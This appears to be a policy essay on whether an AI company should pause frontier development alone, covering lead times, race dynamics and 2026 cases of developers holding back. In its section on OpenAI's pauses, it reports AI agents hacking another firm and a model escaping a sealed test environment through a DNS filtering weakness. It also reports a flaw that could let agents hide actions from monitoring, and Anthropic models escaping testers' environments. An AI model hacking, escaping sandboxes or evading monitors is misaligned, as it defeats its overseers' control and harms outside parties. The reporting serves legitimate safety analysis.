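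Training data and efficiency gains can accumulate as well as chips. The AI Futures Project expects that under a rule sending all computing power to customers, companies might prepare training data in advance and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models.

The objection is weaker when only one company pauses. Its rivals keep training stronger models, so when it resumes, it mostly repeats steps that others have already taken. It may repeat them very quickly, but that need not cause a jump in the capabilities of the world's best model.

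### Whether a leader's halt slows everyone

Campaigners for a pause claim almost the opposite of what Anthropic does. They say that if the leader stopped, AI development would slow worldwide, because competitors would no longer have the leader's research to imitate and would take longer to make the discoveries themselves. The AI Futures Project gives this as one reason for the United States to act without China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

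Gan's assumptions support the claim about speed. The follower's rate of progress falls by four-fifths by the time it catches up with the leader, and nobody advances the frontier in the meantime. If the leader never resumed, under the model's equations the follower would need about 48 months to finish the race, compared with 18 for a leader at full speed.

Critics reply that the gap still closes. The follower slows down most while it is reaching capabilities that the leader already has, and the two may then be almost level as they approach the most dangerous stage. Neither could then risk a long delay, even though delay would be most valuable at that stage. Gan's figures partly support this. When the leader kept just enough research going to finish first, the race lasted almost four years, but total risk was higher than with a faster leader because the less careful country did more of the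 dangerous work.

The balance would be better if the leader used the pause to make its work harder to copy. US companies can't yet protect their models from a hostile state's hackers, so the AI Futures Project warns that China might obtain very advanced capabilities soon after US companies built them. A pause that gave those companies time to improve security might leave the United States further ahead at the level of capability that mattered. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses the extra time to keep pausing, total risk falls from 29 per cent to 18. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter, as restrictions on chip exports might, lengthens the catch-up time to 13.5 months and lowers the risk to 24 per cent. Neither figure includes the cost of the measures.

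The follower might also not race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and that the United States should pursue both unilateral and cooperative efforts to make AI safer. They list being overtaken as one of the three great dangers of an AI race, along with war and loss of control, and point out that a country that races can still be overtaken. A follower less determined than Gan's would leave a paused leader more time.

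### How large the leads are now

The best public evidence about leads compares open-weight models, many of them Chinese, with the closed models of US companies. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the time since a public closed model first matched its score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best US open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were roughly two to six months behind at release.

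Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete and finds open models about 4.4 months behind. For attacks on computer networks, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, cites the institute's July estimate of a lag of four to seven months.

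The gap between open and closed models may be closing. AISI had put it at six to ten months through most of 2025. By Mozilla's figures, the length of the tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models.

The size of the lead also depends on the skill being measured. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was only 95 days behind at release on Raschka's general measure. The US and British governments' testing institutes examined it in July 2026, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether models can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Shen reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) that Kimi K3's overall score was 32.2 per cent, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top US models. The gap did not last,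 and by November Moonshot had published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to a model that Anthropic had released in June.

Gan's formula converts these lags into rough catch-up times. The ratio of catch-up time to lag depends only on the share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion. The ratio is about 1.5 if that share is 58 per cent, 2 if it is 80 per cent and 3 if it is 94 per cent.

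| Measured lag | Catch-up time if 58% is diffusion | If 80% | If 94% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 months (Raschka, general index) | 4.6 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| 4.4 months (Mozilla, length of tasks) | 6.6 months | 9 months | 13 months |
| 4–7 months (AISI, cyberattacks) | 6–10 months | 8–14 months | 12–21 months |

The middle column suggests that if all US companies stopped together, the best open-weight developers would need between six months and a little over a year to catch up. On the general index, the estimate is half the 12 months that Gan assumed. US companies may have unreleased models that reached these scores earlier, as Raschka notes, which would make their true lead longer. Chinese companies may also have better models than the ones they publish, which would make it shorter. The formula also leaves out growth in computing power, so it probably overstates the time available.

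A company that pauses alone has much less time than a leading country, because its nearest rivals are other US companies. Amodei estimated that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They also have plenty of computing power, so they depend less on copying, and the slowdown that protects a leading country helps a leading company little. Under Gan's equations, a rival that has the same computing power and copies nothing would catch up in slightly less time than it is behind. A rival three months behind would take about two and a half months, and a rival one month behind would take just under a month.

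By this estimate, one company could stop all capability research for perhaps one to three months before a competitor passed it. It could hold back a release or delay a single training run for longer, because its research would continue. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is well within these limits.

Even a country's lead is short compared with the time some researchers think safety requires. The AI Futures Project estimates that a US pause without China could gain about a year at most. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long".

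However, a leader that loses its lead can regain it. In Gan's model, a leader that stops for three years falls behind after one year but still finishes first. It resumes with far more computing power than it had before, while the follower, with nobody left to copy, advances at about 13 per cent of the speed the leader could manage from the same point. A company that let a US competitor pass it could not count on regaining the lead, because the competitor would have similar computing power and would not need to copy anyone.

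## Whether a paused developer can still reduce risk

Anthropic's case against pausing alone assumes that a company that falls behind would lose most of its influence over the safety of other companies' models. That influence could come from safety research on the strongest models, methods that rivals copy, competition for staff and customers, advice to governments, and the revenue that pays for all of these. A pause would affect some of these more than others, and some might remain strong. Pausing might even increase the company's influence, since people may take a warning about AI more seriously from a developer that has stopped.

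### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's way of influencing its rivals the "race to the top". A safety-minded company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition then pushes other companies to match them. In his November essay, he distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to "tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". After a few have done so, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate it because nobody directs it.

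The mechanism is plausible. Dave Karpf, a critic of Amodei, notes that Anthropic's competitors offer top engineers eight- or nine-figure salaries (Karpf 2026, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*). A rival that keeps losing such people for the same reason will probably fix the problem if doing so takes little sacrifice. But Amodei gives no example of such a practice and names no company that adopted one, so outsiders can't check how often this happens. The mechanism should also work less well for practices that require more sacrifice. A rival that lost researchers because it refused to slow down would have to slow down to win them back.

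In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei wrote that the race to the top was "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces the exchange. Calvin had complained, among other things, about an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled this better. Amodei takes a milder position in his November essay, writing in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully. He concedes there that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

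### Which practices have spread

Scaling policies are the best evidence of Anthropic's influence. After it published the first one, 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks, and Williams and Freund report that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's. The frameworks then served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

Anthropic shares the credit with METR, which helped originate the idea and has no frontier models of its own, and with governments, which pressed for it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind. Anthropic's example probably explains much of what the frameworks contain, while government pressure may explain why so many companies wrote one.

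When Anthropic set this example in September 2023, it was also behind OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest model. The most widely copied practice in the field therefore came from a company that was near the frontier but not in the lead, and a leader that paused for several months might end up in the same position.

Technical methods have also spread. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. Other developers later adopted it, including Anthropic, which did not yet exist. The method made models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had a commercial reason to copy it. In 2023, Anthropic and a group of researchers outside the big companies separately showed that sparse autoencoders could find recognisable concepts inside language models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their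 own work with them the following year. The first of these experiments used small models, so a paused company could have done them.

Other practices have not spread so far. In 2026, Anthropic began publishing regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including those it used only internally. Williams and Freund found that no other frontier company then explained its decisions in such a structured way. According to Amodei, rivals sometimes use Anthropic's strict filters on biological questions as a selling point against the company, which is the opposite of the effect the race to the top predicts (Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*).

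Good practice can also start with a rival. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and which labs normally keep private. Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, called this a "true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. As 凤凰网's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) points out, Amodei acknowledges in a footnote to his November essay that OpenAI had been assessing the risks of internal training and deployment since the summer. Anthropic's current policy commits it to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. If every company had such a rule, a developer wouldn't need to lead in capabilities for others to adopt its safeguards.

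Influence is harder to trace for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to using them and hoped governments would require all companies to do the same. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on voluntary safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to his. Anthropic's example may have helped, but the companies were also responding to the same president.

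The practices that spread furthest were fairly cheap or commercially useful. A pause is neither, so a company probably can't persuade its rivals to slow down by example alone. A company's example can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Safety research without the newest model

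Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who argue against racing, describe two reasons for thinking that safety research needs the strongest models. Findings from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones, and capable models can do some of the research themselves.

In September, Amodei used the first point to explain why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. In his view, slowing down to study the models of that time would have been like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By contrast, he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them even one or two more years before models reached critical levels of capability.

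There is a good argument for a pause as far as research is concerned, because a developer that stops training keeps the models it has. It can examine them, test them and use them as research assistants, and the staff and chips that would have built their successors can be assigned to this work. If a developer with a three-month lead pauses for six months while its rivals keep their pace, its best model will be about three months behind theirs at the end. The developer can also test rivals' released models as a customer and study the best open-weight models in full detail.

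A paused developer can't study dangerous behaviour that appears only in rivals' unreleased models, and it loses the help of the most capable AI researchers. These losses grow as the pause lengthens and could be serious if the last stage before superintelligence were quick and unlike anything before it. A developer could avoid much of the loss by training a new model but keeping it out of capability research. Anthropic's 14-day wait works this way, since its staff can study the model meanwhile.

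Amodei wanted the whole field to gain a year or two, but a company that pauses alone gains extra time only for itself. Its findings protect the public from rivals' models only if the rivals learn of them in time and use them.

### Time and labour for safety

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes safety research less effective even if the research needs frontier models. Their paper is mainly about states, but this argument applies to companies too. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to work with models at each level of capability before stronger ones replace them. If a generation of models would have lasted six months and a team can finish one study a month, the team completes three studies per generation instead of six. Researchers therefore know less about safety when models reach each later, more dangerous level.

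Competition also draws people and AI systems away from safety work and into making models more capable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give its alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured. A company at the frontier has access to strong models but won't necessarily use them for safety research.

Safety researchers need time with each generation of models as well as access to it. The usual objection to slowing capabilities is that it also slows safety, because better models make each month of research more productive. That is a reason to reach a given capability level eventually, but it doesn't follow that a developer should get there sooner. The objection is more persuasive against a lone pause, because one company can't choose how long each generation lasts for everyone. If its rivals barely slow down, the rest of the field gains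 little time.

The paper also uses a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI development is safe as long as the developer's safety range (the highest capability it can handle safely) stays above its capability frontier (the highest capability it has reached). A developer can use tests to tell when its frontier is about to pass its safety range, but they are of little use unless it can then stop or hold the model back. If a company has decided that stopping would only help its rivals, it gets much less value from its tests and alignment audits, though it can still use them to decide where to add safeguards or as evidence to show a government.

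### Staff, customers and money

A company that stopped training stronger models would probably lose some researchers who want to build them, but companies that continue can lose researchers too. A researcher resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reported that key staff still at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team there, had left at about the same time, partly because of doubts that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. These are individual cases, and Zarkesh notes that few people leave. Still, a pause might attract worried researchers from other companies.

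Customers are less likely to reward a pause. Anthropic earned 83 per cent of its 2025 revenue from usage-based charges, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a summary of the company's stock-market filing. Customers who pay this way can reduce their spending quickly when a rival offers a better model.

The same filing suggests that Anthropic could afford to lose some of them for a while. The company had about $132 billion in cash. In the first half of 2026, it took in $16.3 billion and made an operating loss of $0.7 billion, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. At that rate, the cash would cover nearly four years of costs even if all sales stopped.

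But the costs will rise, because Anthropic has agreed to spend more than $530 billion on computing over the next eight to ten years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. Even payments on the lower figure, spread evenly, would use up the company's cash in two to two and a half years. A pause of a few months therefore looks affordable, especially since Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, but a pause of several years could ruin it if it could not renegotiate these contracts.

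Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a sign that Anthropic is telling investors to expect the opposite of a unilateral pause. Anthropic presents pacing as a task for the whole industry, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not "close the loop", meaning get AI to improve itself. Revenue might pay for safety work, but it also depends on investors and customers who expect faster progress.

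### A voice in policy

Commercial success seems to give a company access to lawmakers. CA23, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, calls this one of the best arguments for it. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic played a key role in passing SB 53 when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous, and that it had argued for a stronger version. In October 2026 its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that federal policymakers had wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill. Anthropic sent a draft to a few congressional offices (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Congress might not ask for ideas from a company that had fallen far behind.

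Whether this access reduces risk depends on what the company asks for. Anthropic publicly opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53 (Lansing, *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026). Anthropic's 2026 draft would have overridden significant parts of state law, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Karpf argues that the company has consistently sought regulation that gives it an advantage over competitors. Experts in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) similarly said that both companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules. A paused company would have less financial interest in weak rules, but more to gain from rules that held back its rivals.

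Amodei's account of past failures suggests that a developer's lead matters less for persuading policymakers than the state of the technology. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026), he recalls that policymakers were hard to convince because AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product. Anthropic and other advocates therefore concentrated on transparency laws, chip export controls and data about AI's effects on jobs, which he says were "not enough". If the main obstacle was that AI didn't yet look dangerous, a paused company could now cite its rivals' models, as well as its own, as evidence of the danger.

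Pausing might make a developer's warnings more believable. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says he is "not worried enough to delay going public". Nate Soares doubts that any company can build superintelligence safely, and thinks a developer that tries anyway has an even greater duty to do everything it can to change the circumstances that make the attempt seem necessary (So8res (2026), *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*). Amodei answered Calvin's doubts by listing decisions that had cost Anthropic money. By the same reasoning, a pause that cost far more would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

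A lone pause might look alarmist, as Karnofsky expected, or like a publicity stunt or a cover for technical trouble. The company would do best to explain what it had found and let outsiders examine the evidence. It would also have to act quickly on any political interest, because politicians may listen to it less once it has lost its lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that laws, public debate and international agreements take time, and that faster AI can't speed them up at will. A short pause could start such a process but would rarely last until it was finished.

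### How a safety-minded leader speeds up the race

Zarkesh describes three ways Anthropic has accelerated the field. It has advanced the frontier itself, Chinese companies have learned from its models through distillation, and its success has pushed OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improving AI. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capability research at all. It later planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable.

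Calvin's complaints include some signs of this change: a team designing the company's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI research and development, and a Claude model that "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call to slow down. That may be a fair defence of Anthropic's sincerity, but ordinary business still puts pressure on competitors.

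A leader can also change what its rivals believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if one actor races, its opponents may conclude that they have to race too, or wrongly decide that mutual restraint is impossible. The belief that others will race anyway can then become self-fulfilling.

Zarkesh is even more worried about the effect on cooperation. Anthropic justifies its place at the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. That justification weakens if it thinks well of its competitors, so it has an incentive to think badly of them. Zarkesh fears that this makes it harder for Anthropic to support a common rule under which it would lose its position. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) infers that, in a race to the top, a company's safety standards may have little effect on rivals that don't trust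 it or talk to it.

This is one former employee's judgement, and Zarkesh also praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work on regulation and the precedents it has set. Some of the acceleration would have happened without Anthropic, since OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies also compete with one another. In Gan's model, too, two labs slow down only modestly when a third almost stops.

### Weighing influence against acceleration

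To settle whether a careful developer does more good at the frontier, one would need to compare the safety that others gain from its presence with the time they lose because of it. Let *s* be the percentage by which a month of its work at the frontier reduces other developers' hazard, and *s*₀ the percentage by which a month of its work would reduce that hazard during a pause. Let *a* be the number of months by which each month of its presence brings dangerous AI closer, and *v* the percentage by which one more month of preparation would reduce the hazard. Staying at the frontier then makes the other developers' models safer on balance if

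s − s₀ > a × v.

In Gan's model, a year of safety research at the usual rate reduces later hazard by almost two-thirds, so *v* is about 8 per cent a month. If the developer's presence speeds up the field by one week a month, *a* is about a quarter, and the speed-up adds 2 per cent a month to later hazard. If pausing would end the developer's influence completely, the developer has to reduce others' hazard by more than 2 per cent a month to justify not pausing. If it would keep half of its influence during a pause, it has to reduce their hazard by more than 4 per cent a month. The table gives the same break-even points over a year.

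| Each month at the frontier speeds up the field by | Needed cut in others' hazard over a year if a pause ends all influence | If half the influence survives a pause |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 3% | 6% |
| One week | 22% | 39% |
| Two weeks | 39% | 63% |

These figures leave out the danger from the developer's own models and the possibility that a more reckless company takes the lead, but they show how much the result depends on *a*. If Anthropic speeds up the field by only a day a month, even modest influence on other companies' safety could outweigh the lost time. If it speeds up the field by a week or more a month, that influence would have to be very large, and low-effort practices such as publishing a framework are unlikely to be enough.

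Researchers could estimate *s* from dated records of which company adopted a safeguard first, when others followed, and whether a law or a government request came in between. They could also ask candidates who turned down a job what reason they gave, and check whether the company then changed the practice. They would need similar records for developers that have fallen behind to estimate *s*₀. To estimate *a*, embedded evaluators could look for training runs that companies brought forward because of a competitor's release, and for plans that companies relaxed when a competitor slowed down.

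## What happened when developers held back

Developers have held back models or training several times, usually for days or weeks. The table lists the clearest cases.

| Developer | What it held back | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Public release of the first Claude | Most of a year | Fear of speeding up the race |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks | A hack by its own AI agents, and signs that a new model could be a dangerous hacker |
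| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its strongest models | 11 days | A model reached the internet without permission |
| Moonshot, October 2026 | Cyberattack material in a model's training data | Permanently, for that model | Fear of misuse |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | No fixed period | Safeguards lagging behind capabilities |
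| Anthropic, November 2026 | Use of each new frontier model in capability research | 14 days | Fear that AI would improve itself too fast |

### The first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it to the public until the following March. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company explained that it had preferred to use the model for safety research, and that it released the model once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 accounted for much of that change.

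Anthropic's decision not to launch before ChatGPT in 2022 was probably expensive. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million users in two months, and Anthropic might have won some of them if it had launched first. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission, and this looks like the largest example. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is forced to act as it does. In 2022 it was a young company with no consumer product and little computing power to spare, so it might have waited anyway.

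Meanwhile, OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, Hao and Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023). Anthropic had not announced that it was holding back, so its pause could not reassure OpenAI, which was racing against a launch that Anthropic had put off. The case is therefore good evidence that a company can lose its market by waiting, but poor evidence about how rivals react to a pause they know about. At most, Anthropic's delay postponed the chatbot boom by the few months between the end of Claude's training and the launch of ChatGPT.

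### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI held back at least three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

The same month, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. Straight after the hack, the company stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement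 learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, and many other jobs were still waiting to move.

OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The only figure it gave was for a new monitoring system, which uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would therefore do about a sixth less of the monitored work. Over 12 weeks, it would lose as much of that work as in a complete two-week stop, so the permanent safeguard may well reduce the company's work more than the pause did. The system can also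 trigger further pauses, because staff who receive an alert must stop the run if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

The August pause did little visible harm to OpenAI's business. By 11 September the company had launched Astra, and Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use had forced it to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. But the pause may not have been an act of commercial restraint. OpenAI's agents had just hacked another firm, so it had to repair its systems whatever its rivals did, and it was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

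*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, reports that another OpenAI model got out of a sealed test environment on 20 September. The model was running as an agent, with the task of finding information inside the environment. It tried its built-in search tool, then tried and failed to reach search engines directly. It then contacted a public chatbot outside by exploiting a weakness in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later.

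OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with tools, but kept ChatGPT and its other public services going. It judged the incident less serious than the July hack, but still decided never to restart the affected training run, even though that run already penalised escapes of this kind. Instead, it decided to begin a new run with more alignment measures.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI spent the pause strengthening its defences and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after fixing them. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites use, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version, so OpenAI's pause made other people's computers a little safer. It is less certain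 how secure OpenAI's own systems became. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found other holes in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had patched the holes affecting its main safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

A shortage of computing power may also explain the September halt. A company that is turning customers away loses less by stopping training, because it can use the chips to serve them. The timing suggests this wasn't the main reason, since OpenAI stopped after an escape and resumed once it had repaired the flaws, but the shortage might still have made stopping easier.

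### Anthropic's delay without an incident

Anthropic's announcement of 30 November is a better test of voluntary restraint because it did not follow an emergency. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safeguards could keep up. More than 100 staff switched to alignment, security and related work, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a news summary citing TechCrunch.

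Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a sacrifice this was. One reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a false claim this public. That makes an outright lie unlikely, but a company can still time a real delay for its own convenience.

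Investors did not seem to expect the delay to do Anthropic serious damage. The company had listed on the stock market on 19 November, raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). On the day of the announcement, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Amodei's essay also proposed laws that would slow down competitors, so investors may have been reacting to that or to something else.

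### How six weeks become two or three days

Lifland's median estimate of two to three days for the pretraining delay comes from the AI Futures Project's model of how AI development speeds up as AI does more of the research. The model's inputs are very uncertain, and the project reports its results as medians across wide ranges. The estimate is so low mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

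A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows why that matters. Suppose a new model would let researchers work faster by a fraction *b*, and it arrives *D* days late. During those days they still have the old model, so they lose only the extra speed. Once the new model arrives, they need

D × b / (1 + b)

days to make up the lost work. If the new model makes research a quarter faster, a 42-day delay sets it back by about eight days. For the setback to be only two or three days, the new model must make research about 5 to 8 per cent faster than the old one did.

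The real delay could be even shorter. Anthropic can use the idle chips for experiments and put any improvements its researchers find into the January run, which might then produce a better model than the November run would have. If another company was going to reach the dangerous capabilities first, Anthropic's delay would not postpone their arrival at all. But moving people out of capability research would slow Anthropic down in a way that postponing one training run does not.

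The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. The effect would also grow over time, since each wait delays research more when AI is doing more of it. If a new model doubled the speed of research, going without it for 14 days would set researchers back by seven days, and the next model would bring another wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), Dewi Gould and J Bostock ran waits of different lengths through the AI Futures Project's model. They give the same basic reason for the modest results: researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

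| Wait before using each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

These figures assume the waits continue for as long as AI is accelerating its own development. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in an AI model. Both sets of estimates come from versions of the same model, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

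Even the longer wait is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped a slowdown would provide. Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, had compared the race to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, Häggström decided that slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

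Lifland's figure of two or three days is the extra time the delay gives everyone else, and it doesn't include any improvement in the safety of Anthropic's next model. If six weeks of work make that model's weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. But a delay that barely slows Anthropic's research also gives its rivals little chance to catch up, so we can learn very little from it about the kind of pause that Anthropic has refused to promise.

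### Restraint without a delay

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, weakened one of its model's abilities instead of delaying the release. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the new one kept about five-sixths of the improvement.

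Even so, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on Raschka's index and was still good at hacking in the British government's tests. Moonshot may have wanted to avoid trouble with governments as much as misuse, since government testers had already examined its previous model. Whatever its motive, Moonshot accepted a small loss of capability while trailing its competitors, without any agreement that others would do the same. This is some evidence that developers who are behind will sometimes hold back, though Moonshot did not slow down.

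### How rivals responded

Only the case of the first Claude offers much sign that a rival gained customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both kept selling their existing models during the 2026 pauses. Anthropic faced a more severe test in June, when the US government took its best models off the market for 20 days and then restricted OpenAI's too (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*). Some customers may have left, but the interruption did not cripple the company, which still raised a record sum from investors five months later. Anthropic would have been more exposed if OpenAI had been free to sell its strongest models throughout.

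There is also no clear sign that staff left for rivals. The OpenAI resignations that Siddiqui mentions came before the company discussed slowing down with its rivals, and may have been one reason it did. Within Anthropic, people moved from building products and capabilities to safety work, which is the shift a pause is supposed to produce.

Some of the restraint seems to have spread, but the order of events makes this hard to establish. In August, Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic had argued only days earlier that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, and had pointed to a 186-page risk report. By late September, if 北京商报 is right, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams and paused non-essential training. However, it did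 so after finding that its own models had escaped from outside testers' environments three times, so similar accidents, rather than imitation, may explain why both companies slowed down.

The September calls for a general slowdown raise the same difficulty. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea within a day of Amodei publishing his essay on 12 September. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, so he was not simply following Anthropic. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay. His opposition is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells chips to all of these labs.

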